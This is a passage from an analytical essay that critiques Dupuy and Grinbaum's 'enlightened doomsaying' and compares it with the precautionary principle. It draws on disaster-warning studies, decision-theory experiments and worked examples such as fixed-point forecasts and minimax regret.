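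Sharma names three severe floods, in 1978, 1995 and 1998. If these were the only ones, about one crossing in nine led to a severe flood. If leaving cost a family 500 rupees in lost wages each time, and staying through a severe flood cost them 3,000 rupees, obeying every warning would save them an average of about 333 rupees per warning, less than the 500 they lost by leaving. They could therefore fully believe in floods and still ignore the policeman, but they would have good reason to obey a warning that reliably picked out the severe floods.

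The Yamuna had also flooded many times before, although Dupuy and Grinbaum present these families as facing something unprecedented. Sharma offers no survey data, so even the claim that the families were indifferent rests on one practitioner's judgement.

The second quotation concerns the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz, which erupted on 13 November 1985. The eruption melted part of the ice cap and sent mudflows down the valleys at up to 45 kilometres an hour. According to the National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991), a study based partly on interviews with survivors and officials, between 20,000 and 24,000 people died in the town of Armero. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote the study's question of how the mudflows could surprise so many people despite accurate risk assessments and efforts to educate the public, but they don't report the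 answer.

The National Research Council's chapter *The Warning Period* (1991) follows the day of the Armero disaster hour by hour. Ash began falling on the town at about five in the afternoon. The regional emergency committee met at the same time and listed Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate. By several accounts, though, radio announcers and the town's priest told people to stay calm and indoors. The regional Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation at about half past seven, but the researchers found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. A storm kept cutting off the electricity. The main eruption began just after nine, and the mud reached Armero some time after eleven. Local officials may have had an hour and three quarters to raise the alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

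Most residents therefore didn't know what was coming, so they are not examples of people who knew but didn't believe. The mayor, however, had heard that mud was on its way, but he reportedly expected it to move slowly and leave him plenty of time. Some people said he was on the radio, saying he saw little danger, when the flow swept him away. He seems to have been mistaken about how fast the mud would move, although Dupuy might call this disbelief.

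One finding does support Dupuy. Most families apparently used the general uncertainty to justify carrying on as usual, which is close to what he means by an alibi. But they really were uncertain, and better information helped. Friends and relatives, probably in a town upstream, phoned some families, and those who acted quickly had time to escape. The researchers could interview only survivors, so they could not count the people who ignored such a call.

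The chapter also lists factors that sociologists have found to influence how people respond to warnings. People are more likely to act if they think the threat is real, expect it to affect them and can picture it as serious. These conditions are close to what Dupuy means by belief. But people's responses also depend on what kind of message they get, whether anyone confirms it and whether they can make a plan and carry it out.

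Recent research supports this longer list. For *Risk Communication Strategies Used During the Rising Water Levels* (2025), Turere and Nyaga held seven focus groups with 75 people about flooding at Lake Naivasha in Kenya. The participants understood climate change, connected it with their own experience and had received warnings, but found the warnings unclear. In Accra, Ghana, researchers found that information about floods got people talking but did little to make them prepare (*Why aren't people in Accra better prepared for floods?*, The Conversation). This gap between information and action is better evidence for Dupuy than either of his own cases. But people in Accra responded better when experts discussed their doubts with them, so a lack of trust may have been part of the problem.

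After the floods of July 2021 in western Germany, Annegret Thieken and her colleagues surveyed about 1,300 affected residents. Around a third had received no warning. Of those who had been warned, 85 per cent did not expect a very severe flood, and 46 per cent did not know how to protect themselves. The 85 per cent had not necessarily known that a severe flood was coming, since some had received warnings that did not make this clear, so they are not clear examples of the disbelief Dupuy describes.

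### Risks without solutions

Dupuy also relies on the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed an "inverse principle of risk evaluation". Under this principle, a community's readiness to recognise a risk depends on how far it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that people flatly deny a risk if a solution would require a leap into the unknown. Fleming based his principle on numerous examples, but Dupuy and Grinbaum describe none of them, so readers can't judge how well it is supported.

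This is Dupuy's most direct evidence about disbelief, and it is plausible. In a town where everyone works at one factory, people have a strong motive not to notice that it is poisoning the river. If a second employer arrives, they may soon notice, because they depend less on the factory.

But people without a solution can also become resigned. India Water Portal's *Options for flood risk reduction* reports on communities that flooded every year, found no way to reduce their losses and grew fatalistic. They expected the next flood but thought they could do nothing about it. A frightening description of the flood might persuade someone who denies the risk, but a fatalist needs a workable way to reduce the damage. If Fleming is right, research into alternatives also makes people more willing to see a danger, which supports the Wingspread participants, who wanted every alternative examined.

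### What the gamblers did

Dupuy and Grinbaum take the rest of their evidence from experiments on choice. They cite Ellsberg's urns to show that people have an "aversion to not knowing", and write that Ellsberg confirmed this by surveying an elite group of economists. Ellsberg claimed less in his 1961 paper. He had collected the answers informally, not in an experiment, and he named economists who kept to Savage's theory, including Paul Samuelson. Later experiments have often confirmed that most people prefer the urn whose contents they know.

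A bettor who avoids the unknown urn does so because he accepts that he doesn't know the mix, so his choice involves no disbelief. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that if such a person could also do nothing, he would prefer doing nothing to either the unknown or something fairly bad. But Ellsberg's bettors had to pick an urn, so their choices don't test this. The effect of doing nothing also varies. A minister who does nothing about an application for a new pesticide keeps it off the market, while one who does nothing about emissions lets the warming continue. The same dislike of the unknown could therefore make people cautious in the first case and passive in the second.

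The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered people three choices between a smaller prize and a larger but less likely one. Dupuy and Grinbaum report the results:

| | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Share choosing the smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| Two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage | $30 for certain in the second stage | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage | 74% |
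| One-stage equivalent of that game | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

Players had to choose before the two-stage game began. Someone who picks the larger prize therefore has a 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, chance of winning $45, exactly as in the last row. Yet most people preferred the smaller prize in the two-stage game and the larger one in its equivalent. Under Savage's theory the first choice should go the same way as well. If *u* is the utility of a prize, and winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who prefers the sure $30 has:

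*u*(30) > 0.8 × *u*(45)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the comparison in the other two choices, so her preference should stay the same. The first and third results together show that people put a special value on certainty. The second shows that they do so even when the certainty is an illusion, because they will probably never reach the stage at which the $30 is certain.

Dupuy and Grinbaum think this illusion distorts the debate on climate change. In their view, people prefer a strong economy to cutting emissions because a strong economy would certainly help if disaster struck, while cutting emissions only makes disaster less likely. The comparison with Tversky and Kahneman's game is loose, because neither option in the game changed the chance of reaching the second stage. Suppose getting richer reduces a country's loss in a disaster from 100 to 70 but raises the chance of disaster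 from 20 to 40 per cent. Leaving aside the other benefits of wealth, the average loss is 28 if the country gets richer and 20 if it doesn't. Someone who looks only at what happens after disaster strikes will wrongly choose to get richer. They have to imagine the disaster to make this mistake, so disbelief doesn't explain it either.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also cite an experiment by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who asked people about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Most respondents, including doctors, thought someone with a positive result had a 95 per cent chance of being ill. The right answer is about 2 per cent, since roughly 50 healthy people will test positive for every sick one. When the researchers described the problem in numbers of people, most respondents solved it. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people will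 reason badly about one-off events, which have no frequencies. This may be true, but the doctors made an error in arithmetic, and a clearer description was enough to correct it.

Some of this research even suggests that uncertainty does interfere with action. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who found that people are reluctant to think through possibilities that may turn out to be false. In one of their games, some players betrayed their partner when they knew what he had done, whether or not he had betrayed them, but cooperated when they didn't know. They broke Savage's rule about the train and the car only because they were uncertain.

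Dupuy and Grinbaum's own explanation of disbelief leads to the same conclusion. They say that people freeze before a singular event because they have no information about it and no experience of anything like it. If so, people's paralysis comes from what they don't know, and Dupuy can't dismiss uncertainty as an alibi.

### Excuses, costs and other people

Even if Dupuy is right about psychology, the precautionary principle may still be a good rule, just as a hospital's handwashing rule can be good even though some surgeons forget to follow it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes versions of the principle about how people should choose policies from versions about what they should believe, and neither kind is a theory of what motivates people.

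The versions of the precautionary principle that concern belief come closer to Dupuy's concern, because they could require officials to accept on limited evidence that a danger is real. But a rule can only make officials include the danger in their calculations, and Dupuy thinks they must also feel that it is real. He therefore proposes treating the catastrophe as certain.

If uncertainty is an alibi for inaction, there is good reason to forbid its use as one, as the Rio Declaration does. Dupuy could reply that a minister who doesn't believe in the danger will find another excuse, such as cost. He is right that no legal text can make people want to act. But the law can work even if not everyone believes in the danger. Where authorities have a duty to act, as under Article 5 of the French Charter, a few convinced people can remind a sceptical minister of that duty or challenge her in court.

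People who believe in a danger may also have good reasons for doing nothing. PreventionWeb's *Risk communication in disaster risk reduction* mentions costs and limits on people's ability to act, as well as whether they understand and trust the message. A family without savings may believe a warning but have no way to leave.

The benefit a government gets from cutting emissions also depends on what other governments do. Suppose ten countries can each pay 3 to cut their emissions, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Cutting leaves a country 2 worse off than not cutting, whatever the others do, yet if all ten cut, each gains 7. Every government may therefore be wholly convinced of the danger and still wait for the others. A government that builds higher sea walls while refusing to cut its emissions plainly believes that the sea will rise. An enforceable treaty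 might solve this problem, but more conviction wouldn't.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases is the usual example of governments acting on a warning. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Diplomats signed it before scientists had established that the gases caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. But British scientists had reported the hole in 1985, so Dupuy could say that governments had once again waited for the catastrophe, or at least for its beginning.

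In the late 1970s, the United States, Canada and Sweden restricted the gases in spray cans because chemists had predicted damage that nobody had yet observed. This was long before the Rio Declaration or the Barnier law, so it counts against Dupuy's claim that before the precautionary principle, governments simply waited.

The example fits Fleming's principle better than Dupuy's. Manufacturers could easily replace the gases in deodorant with a pump or another propellant. The gases were harder to replace in refrigerators, and governments took another decade to agree on that use. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, resisted strict limits for years. It was already working on substitutes when it finally announced in 1988 that it would stop making the gases.

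Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. Their "impossibility of believing" is therefore only a tendency, and two case studies can't show how strong it is. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects many more. Gee concludes in its chapter *More or less precaution?* that societies have a limited capacity to foresee and forestall disasters, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action. Asbestos is a clear example. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. Some asbestos companies concealed medical findings about their workers, which they would have had little reason to do if they hadn't believed the findings.

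*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* consists mostly of cases in which people acted too late, but governments have also acted on dangers that never materialised. In 1976 American health officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that did not come. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the collection's second volume and found only four genuine ones, including this one. The officials remembered the influenza of 1918, and Dupuy could say that this precedent made the danger believable. But governments also restricted CFC spray cans to prevent the loss of the ozone layer, which had no precedent.

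## Dupuy's alternative: treating the catastrophe as certain in order to avoid it

People who cannot believe in a catastrophe will not act just because an official tells them it is possible. Dupuy therefore asks them to think of it as already part of the future. This is the idea behind enlightened doomsaying, and Dupuy and Grinbaum developed it into a procedure they call ongoing normative assessment. They start by observing that experts who study the future usually overlook how their own announcements affect it.

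### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Dupuy and Grinbaum accept forecasting only where the forecast obviously has no effect on what it describes. An eclipse forecast meets this condition, but a traffic forecast may not, because drivers who hear it may stay at home. Suppose 10,000 drivers plan to leave Paris on Saturday morning, and one stays at home for every two cars the traffic office announces. If the office announces 10,000 cars, only 5,000 set out and the forecast is wrong.

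Planners often use scenarios instead, describing several possible futures and asking which decisions lead to each. The French philosopher Gaston Berger founded a school of scenario planning called *prospective* in the 1950s. Bertrand de Jouvenel, also French, argued in 1964 that there can be no science of the future, because the future consists of possibilities, not facts.

Dupuy and Grinbaum object that scenario writers treat human decisions as an outside input. Climate modellers, for example, expected between 1.5 and 6 degrees of warming by 2100, and about half of that uncertainty came from not knowing what governments would do. But governments' decisions depend partly on what the modellers tell them, and such a wide range may itself discourage governments from acting.

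This is a fair complaint about many scenarios, but it doesn't make forecasting impossible. The traffic office can look for a number that will still be right after publication, which mathematicians call a fixed point. If it announces 6,667 cars, about 3,333 drivers stay at home and 6,667 set out. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon used the same idea to show that a pollster could in principle publish an accurate election forecast even if it swayed voters, provided a small change in the forecast never caused a sudden jump in the vote.

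### Projected time

Dupuy distinguishes two kinds of time. In what he calls occurring time, the past is settled and the future branches like a decision tree. In projected time, the future is settled too, and it forms a loop with the past. The future is a fixed point of this loop because people react to the future they expect, and their reactions bring it about. His model is the French economic planning that Pierre Massé directed in the early 1960s. Dupuy (2003) writes in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* that the planners used research and consultation to produce an image of the future attractive enough to want and credible enough to prompt the actions that would realise it. A steelmaker might build a furnace because he expected carmakers to expand, while the carmakers expanded because they expected to find steel. Projected time has no branches, so anything that never happens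 was impossible all along. The past also depends on the future in a limited sense, since people would have expected something else if the future had been different. Dupuy connects this with an ancient Greek argument, summarised on Stanford University's page about him, that three beliefs cannot all be true: the past is fixed, the possible cannot lead to the impossible, and the future is open.

Economists can explain Massé's planning without a new theory of time. In a footnote, Dupuy links it to "rational expectations", a standard method in which economists look for forecasts that remain correct once people act on them. The traffic office can likewise arrive at 6,667 while believing that every driver is free to stay at home. Dupuy instead needs projected time because he wants the announced future to seem real enough to frighten people.

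### The procedure

A planner who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs an image of the future that makes people act against it. In their two papers of 2005, Dupuy and Grinbaum describe a procedure with five main parts:

1. Researchers and the public work out an image of the future "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive" and credible enough to make people block it.
2. Everyone involved in the decision adopts this image as a common reference point, much as banks and ministries use the same growth forecast.
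3. They treat the catastrophe as inevitable and act to stop it.
4. They keep revising the image, because their own reactions change the future.
5. They also keep revising the norms by which they judge new facts.

The image of the catastrophe is hard to get right. If it is too mild, nobody will act, but people who think a disaster is beyond repair may become paralysed. Timing is also a problem, because few people believe a very early warning, and a late one may come when nothing can be prevented.

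Dupuy and Grinbaum also explain why they don't promise a better future instead. Hard times now and prosperity later might give the best average result, but they doubt that voters would accept the hardship. Like Jonas, they think that people often discover how much they value something only when they fear losing it. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that fear works better than hope, and the French planners relied on an attractive image of the future.

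Nobody can know in advance whether the procedure will prevent the catastrophe, so Dupuy and Grinbaum propose to judge it by whether the people involved agree at all times that they are following it correctly. But a regulator and the companies it supervises could easily settle on a comfortable image and agree that they were following the procedure correctly. In the same paper, Dupuy and Grinbaum reject duty-based ethics because good procedures, even democratic ones, can lead people "into an abyss", and this objection also applies to their own test.

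They say that some people already use the method intuitively, such as Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004, Stevens said that his force had stopped terrorist attacks, but that "there is an inevitability that some sort of attack will get through". He added that his job was to make sure it did not happen.

Stevens can be right on both points without any special theory of time. Suppose terrorists plan 20 attacks, and the police have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and it approaches certainty with more attempts. A successful attack is then almost inevitable in the long run, though the police can reasonably expect to stop the next one.

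This explanation depends on repeated attempts, so the example is a poor guide to one-off events. Stevens also had precedents. He spoke in the same month that bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, so few Londoners can have found an attack unbelievable.

On 7 July 2005, after Stevens had retired, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. It is hard to say what this means for the method, because Dupuy and Grinbaum could say that the attack had always been part of the future, but they could also have said, if the bombers had been caught, that treating the attack as inevitable had prevented it.

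### An inevitable catastrophe with almost no weight

Dupuy and Grinbaum raise the most obvious objection themselves. If people avoid the catastrophe, it was never in the future, so how can a future that contained it have guided them? The problem is worse in projected time, where whatever never happens was impossible, so people who prevented the catastrophe would have to conclude that they had worked to stop something that could not have happened.

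Their answer is that the catastrophe must be inscribed in the future "with some vanishing, non-zero weight", and that this is why it doesn't occur. In the essay with the die example, Dupuy explains the idea in terms of deterrence: if the image of the catastrophe deterred people perfectly, there would be no catastrophe in the future, and so nothing to deter them. The loop must therefore contain a flaw. He adds "barring an accident" to his maxim, and writes that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it fails with a small probability ε; if ε were zero, deterrence would not work at all.

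There is a sensible idea here, which a town behind a dyke can illustrate. If nobody worries about floods, the dyke decays and the chance of a serious flood in the next ten years is 40 per cent. The more worried people are, the better they maintain it. Suppose that when officials announce a chance *p*, the actual chance becomes:

0.4 / (1 + 30*p*)

| Announced chance of a flood | Actual chance after people react |
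|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | about 3% |

Only the announcement of 10 per cent comes true. Officials cannot truthfully announce zero, because a town that felt perfectly safe would neglect its dyke. Dupuy says that people will keep the danger small only if some of it remains.

But the 10 per cent is an ordinary probability well above zero. For the fixed point to be 0.1 per cent, announcing a 0.1 per cent chance would have to make people reduce the danger to one four-hundredth of its original level. A tiny weight therefore works only if people react very strongly to tiny chances, which is hard to square with Dupuy's starting claim that people ignore large chances of catastrophe.

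Dupuy and Grinbaum would reject this reading anyway. They write that the weight "is not the objective probability of the catastrophe" and has nothing to do with how often it occurs. This seems to leave room for a subjective probability, but if the minister in the earlier examples used a vanishingly small one, she would approve almost anything. Her technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −90 if it is dangerous, so if she gives danger a weight of one in a thousand, approval is worth 9.9. If the weight were infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive real number, the loss could never outweigh even one cent of benefit.

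If she instead follows the word "inevitable" and treats the catastrophe as certain to follow from approval, approval is worth −90 and she refuses. Her decision depends on which half of the phrase she follows, and Dupuy and Grinbaum give no rule for combining the two. "Inevitable" also helps her only if it means "inevitable if I approve". If the catastrophe will come whatever she does, she gains nothing by refusing. Once she adds the condition, the claim is no longer paradoxical and becomes an ordinary warning about what will happen unless someone acts.

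The weight might instead be a measure of attention. Stevens kept the next attack in mind, presumably without multiplying losses by probabilities. An institution can do the same by reserving part of every meeting for the worst case. This is useful, and it fits the claim that the weight is not a probability. But officials can't use it to determine which technology to refuse or how much to spend on a dyke.

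### How Dupuy's answer changed

In 2003, Dupuy called ε the probability of an accident, though he already thought it an unusual kind of probability. He insisted that deterrence works because the accident is actually written into the future, like a slip of the pen, and not because an accident is merely possible. He compared the future to a superposition in quantum mechanics, in which a particle is in a combination of two states until someone measures it. Here the two states are the catastrophe and its absence.

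By 2020 Dupuy had decided that the weight could not be a probability. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, he argues that probabilities apply to alternatives, such as rain or no rain, but a necessary future has no alternatives. It contains both the catastrophe and its absence. He still calls this future indeterminate, but no longer wants to rely on the comparison with quantum mechanics, which he says would raise too many problems.

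Dupuy is right to be wary of the comparison with quantum superposition. Physicists can test the probabilities their equations give by preparing the same superposition thousands of times and counting the results, but nobody can do this with a nuclear war. Without the comparison, though, it is even harder to say how large the weight is. Dupuy says only that it should be as small as possible, and infinitesimal for a catastrophe such as a world nuclear war.

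Dupuy's 2020 article also conflicts with summaries of his proposal as treating the catastrophe as certain. In it, he argues with France's "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, called the collapse certain around 2030, give or take a few years. In a footnote, Dupuy complains that some of these writers credit him with the formula that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. He calls this formula absurd. Certainty concerns what people know and differs from necessity, which means that an event cannot fail to happen.

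He also thinks that announcing a certain collapse makes it more likely by discouraging people, and that assuming everything will turn out well makes it more likely too. He quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to cause it, while those who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. This is good advice, but a person can follow it just by believing that war is possible and that her actions matter.

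In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne (2025) attribute the quarrel largely to a misunderstanding on both sides. Dupuy wants the catastrophe to seem inevitable but remain indeterminate, so that people don't give up. For their own alternative, they use the distinction between an event and a situation made by Berger, whose tradition Dupuy and Grinbaum had rejected.

Dupuy also admits in 2020 that an ordinary conditional warning poses no logical problem. His example is Bison Futé, a French traffic service that predicts the jams that will form if drivers don't change their plans. The self-contradiction therefore appears only when someone claims to announce the one future that will happen. Dupuy makes that stronger claim because he thinks a merely possible catastrophe won't move people to act. If a conditional warning can move them, as the chemists' warning about spray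 cans did, they don't need projected time.

The stronger claim may also be harder to believe. Dupuy says that a lone prophet succeeds more easily if his listeners don't know that he has allowed for their reactions. In the democratic version he proposes for modern societies, a group agrees to treat a particular future as fixed, and everyone knows how the method works. But people who know that a disaster has been announced in order to prevent it may find it hard to fear.

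Dupuy uses near misses to make it easier to imagine a future that contains both outcomes. Nuclear powers came close to war several dozen times during the Cold War and afterwards. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that deterrence didn't work and that the world had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent. As a personal example, he says he is still shaken that his daughter took an Air France flight from Rio to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared in the Atlantic.

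Near misses frighten people into being careful, but relying on them is dangerous. If there had been 30 near misses, each with a 2 per cent chance of turning into war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 45 per cent. A government would do better to use military exercises to frighten its generals.

Bryar (2024), in *MAD Thinking*, a review of two of Dupuy's books, describes the paradox behind this argument. Nuclear deterrence has to work perfectly, because one failure could end everything, but if it worked perfectly, nobody would have any reason to fear it. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes a simpler explanation from the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote that deterrence works well partly because of a "lurking fear" that it may fail. Brodie's explanation requires people to think that failure is possible, but it doesn't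 require a future catastrophe to be certain.

An essay in The Philosophical Salon makes the proposal easier to follow by treating Dupuy's fixed point as the disaster, which the world drifts towards unless people intervene. But this means the disaster is no longer inevitable, and acting against it is ordinary prevention. Dupuy rules out this reading in the essay with the die example, because if the catastrophe were the fixed point, it would trigger the actions that cancelled it.

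### Black balls and a drunk driver

The assessment is "normative" because of a separate argument about hindsight. Dupuy and Grinbaum imagine an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black and the rest white. Someone who has to bet on the colour of the next ball should always bet on black, and he was still right to do so if a white ball comes out. They think every current method, including the precautionary principle, judges decisions this way, by what people could know when they made them.

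Moral judgement seems to work differently. A man who knows he has drunk too much drives home, brakes late at a red light and skids past the pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child on the crossing, the law and other people judge him far more harshly than if it had been empty, although he drove in the same way. Philosophers call this moral luck.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also use the British philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to paint masterpieces. Williams argues that only success could justify the painter, and that success depends partly on luck. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that humanity has made a similar choice by developing its technical powers. Nobody can know how later generations will judge this choice, but people can know that the judgement will depend on facts not yet available, and can therefore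 act so that their descendants never have to say "too late!"

In his 2010 essay, Dupuy says this is scandalous for any ethics that weighs costs and benefits, because the later judgement takes account of events that nobody could have foreseen, even as a probability.

But whether someone chose rationally and whether he is to blame are different questions. The drunk driver made the same bad choice in both cases, and a friend at the party would have had the same reason to take away his keys. The child's death changes what the man must answer for and how the law punishes him, but not what he should have done at the party.

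Dupuy and Grinbaum's own variant, in which a sober driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, supports this reply. Williams discussed a lorry driver in this position, who will feel something about the death that a bystander won't. We may think less of the driver if he feels nothing, but we don't conclude that he should have stayed at home because, as with the white ball, a bad outcome doesn't make the choice a bad one.

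A minister who has to decide today cannot use facts that will come to light in thirty years. If she tries to estimate how her successors will judge her, she has to consider how likely each outcome is, and she is back to weighing harms and benefits, with blame included. She may also become too defensive, because people will trace a disaster to her approval, but patients who die for lack of a treatment she banned may never learn that it could have existed. Dupuy's argument would also remove, at least morally, the Barnier law's protection against hindsight.

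The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Dupuy says about nuclear weapons. He concluded in 2021 that, if future events are necessary, threatening to destroy a third of the world's population is no different from doing it, and that a state with the means to kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them. But moral luck depends on the difference between a disaster that happens and one that doesn't. Without that difference, it is unclear why the driver who meets nobody should be judged more gently.

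### Regret worked out in advance

Part of the argument can be saved. The minister can ask today which decision she would most regret if she knew how things turned out. Dupuy and Grinbaum don't offer a formula for this, but a reconstruction is possible with a rule called minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, before he published his theory of subjective probability. The regret of an option *a* in a situation *s* is the gap between its value and that of the best option in the same situation:

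regret(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*)

Here *v* is the value of an option and *b* runs through all the options available. The minister chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If she can only approve the technology or ban it, the largest regret is 90 for approval, when the technology turns out to be dangerous, and 10 for a ban, when it turns out to be safe. She bans it. The possibility of waiting changes her decision:

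| Decision | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the technology at once | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait, learn the truth, allow it only if safe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, allow it anyway | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Ban it for good | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She should now wait for the research. Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, research is better than a permanent ban, because she would regret the ban if the technology turned out to be safe. Even if the research lowered her payoff by 2 whatever it found, her largest regret would be only 2.

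This captures much of what Dupuy wants. The minister looks back from the future and judges her decision by what happened, without needing a probability. It also corrects a bias in his account, since he imagines descendants who complain that people acted too late, but none who complain that people gave up too much.

But minimax regret has serious faults. Like maximin, it ignores how likely the danger is. The minister's decision can also depend on an option she rejects. Suppose a company proposes a riskier version, worth 200 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and no research is possible. If the technology is safe, she would now regret the ban by 200 and the original version by 190. If it is dangerous, she would regret the original by 90 and the riskier version by 300. The largest regrets are therefore 200 for the ban, 190 for the original and 300 for the riskier version, so she approves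 the original, which she would have banned if the company had not proposed the riskier version.

The reconstruction also leaves out much of what Dupuy and Grinbaum meant. The minister can calculate regret only for outcomes she has thought of, using today's values, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum expect later generations to know new facts and hold different norms. A century ago, few officials would have considered the destruction of a wetland a loss. Regret also requires survivors, and Bryar points out that after a nuclear catastrophe nobody would be left to look back and work out what had made it possible.

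### What an institution would do on Monday morning

Suppose a precautionary agency and a doomsaying agency are both responsible for the minister's technology. Officials at the precautionary agency read new studies, ask whether there are reasonable grounds for concern, compare possible measures and set a date for reviewing the one they choose.

Officials at the doomsaying agency begin by writing a history of the disaster. They set it ten years in the future, describe how it happened and identify the decisions from this month that made it possible. This may be the most useful part of the method. The American psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise, the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. In experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people gave more concrete reasons for an event when they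 were told to regard it as certain. Placing the event in the past rather than the future had less effect. This supports Dupuy's idea that certainty focuses people's attention, though people can temporarily treat an event as certain without adopting a new theory of time.

The officials then send their history to companies, insurers and other ministries, and try to get them to plan around it. A precautionary agency would also consult these groups, but it wouldn't ask them all to plan for the same future. Agreement could help if each group is waiting for another to act first. It could also make them all overlook the same danger, if the disaster that comes differs from the one the officials described.

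Near misses would get more attention too. If a safety valve failed last week and did no harm, the doomsaying agency would investigate the failure as though people had died, and revise its history of the disaster if necessary. Aviation authorities already collect reports of near misses, so a precautionary agency could easily do the same.

The two agencies differ most clearly when research shows that the technology is safe. The precautionary agency can then lift its temporary measures and stop considering the risk. The doomsaying agency may also lift the measures, but it has to keep considering the catastrophe, because the weight it gives the catastrophe must never fall to zero. This protects officials against complacency, but their attention is limited, and an hour's meeting on 40 catastrophes leaves 90 seconds for each.

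Suppose a company asks an agency that follows Dupuy's doomsaying for permission to start selling a technology. The officials have a vivid account of what could go wrong, but they still need a rule for deciding how much benefit to give up to avoid it.

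## Proportionate precaution against a focus on the worst case

The French economist Olivier Godard, who, like Dupuy, worked at the École Polytechnique, thinks officials can already use the precautionary principle to decide how much benefit to give up. In his view, they should act early, but their measures should be provisional and proportionate. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, Godard (2006) argues that the principle has rightly remained separate from catastrophism, because none of the forms of catastrophism he examines is consistent.

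He also thinks many critics attack a rule that no legislator enacted. Godard (1998) denied that the principle could be a rule of abstention, which would forbid anything that might do harm. According to *Le principe de précaution* (2021), French lawmakers and judges rarely apply the principle, and people invoke it to defend or criticise decisions that have nothing to do with it.

### From Jonas to a ban on everything

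Godard blames the confusion partly on Hans Jonas, whose book many people regard as the philosophical basis of precaution. He criticised Jonas in a lecture he gave in March 2002 with the crisis researcher Patrick Lagadec, published as *Crises et précaution* (Godard and Lagadec, 2003). His argument has five steps:

1. Jonas forbids any action that could end humanity or destroy what makes people human, however unlikely this is and whatever the benefits.
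2. He limits the rule to actions of this kind, so people must be able to tell them apart from all the others.
3. He also holds that science will always lag behind technology and can never foresee all its distant effects.
4. People can therefore never be certain that an apparently harmless action won't lead to the end of humanity by some route they have overlooked, so they must treat every action as potentially apocalyptic.
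5. A rule that condemns every action equally cannot help anyone choose between them, and humanity can hardly save itself by doing nothing at all.

Godard calls this result "levelling by the worst". He compares it to the butterfly whose wingbeat sets off a cyclone on the other side of the world. If every action could set off a catastrophe in this way, the apocalypse may be worth meditating on, but doing so gives a government no reason to prefer one policy to another.

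Jonas does not have to accept the fourth step. He could forbid an action only when someone can describe a believable way for it to cause disaster, such as through a known chemical reaction. His rule would then cover nuclear weapons but not bicycles. He would have to accept Godard's main point, that some fears are better supported than others, but he could still refuse to weigh benefits against a danger that met this condition.

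In France, the rule of abstention spread to dangers far smaller than the end of humanity. Godard's first example comes from the scandal over blood products contaminated with HIV. A legal officer told the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, that without certainty, people must treat a hypothesis as valid until someone refutes it. In a 1998 report on health law, the Conseil then described precaution as a duty to prove the absence of risk. Godard says the Conseil chose this definition because it made the principle easy to reject as a basis for doctors' liability. Because of the report, many people nevertheless came to believe that the principle imposed this duty, although the Barnier law contains nothing like it.

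### Should weaker evidence mean stricter measures?

Godard says officials choosing a measure should consider how serious the harm could be, how much safety the government has promised, how scientifically plausible the danger is, and what the measure would cost, including any benefits the public would give up. Officials might therefore ban a substance where good substitutes exist and allow it where none do. Their options range from monitoring new studies to public information, taxes, temporary suspension and a permanent ban.

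He thinks the first three considerations would be familiar to any economist, so he partly agrees with Dupuy that precaution resembles cost-benefit analysis. The fourth is more specific to precaution. He defends the view, which he also finds in Kourilsky and Viney's report, that stricter measures require stronger evidence. What he calls "eradicating" precaution instead calls for stricter measures when the evidence is weaker, a view he thinks is common in the press during a food scare.

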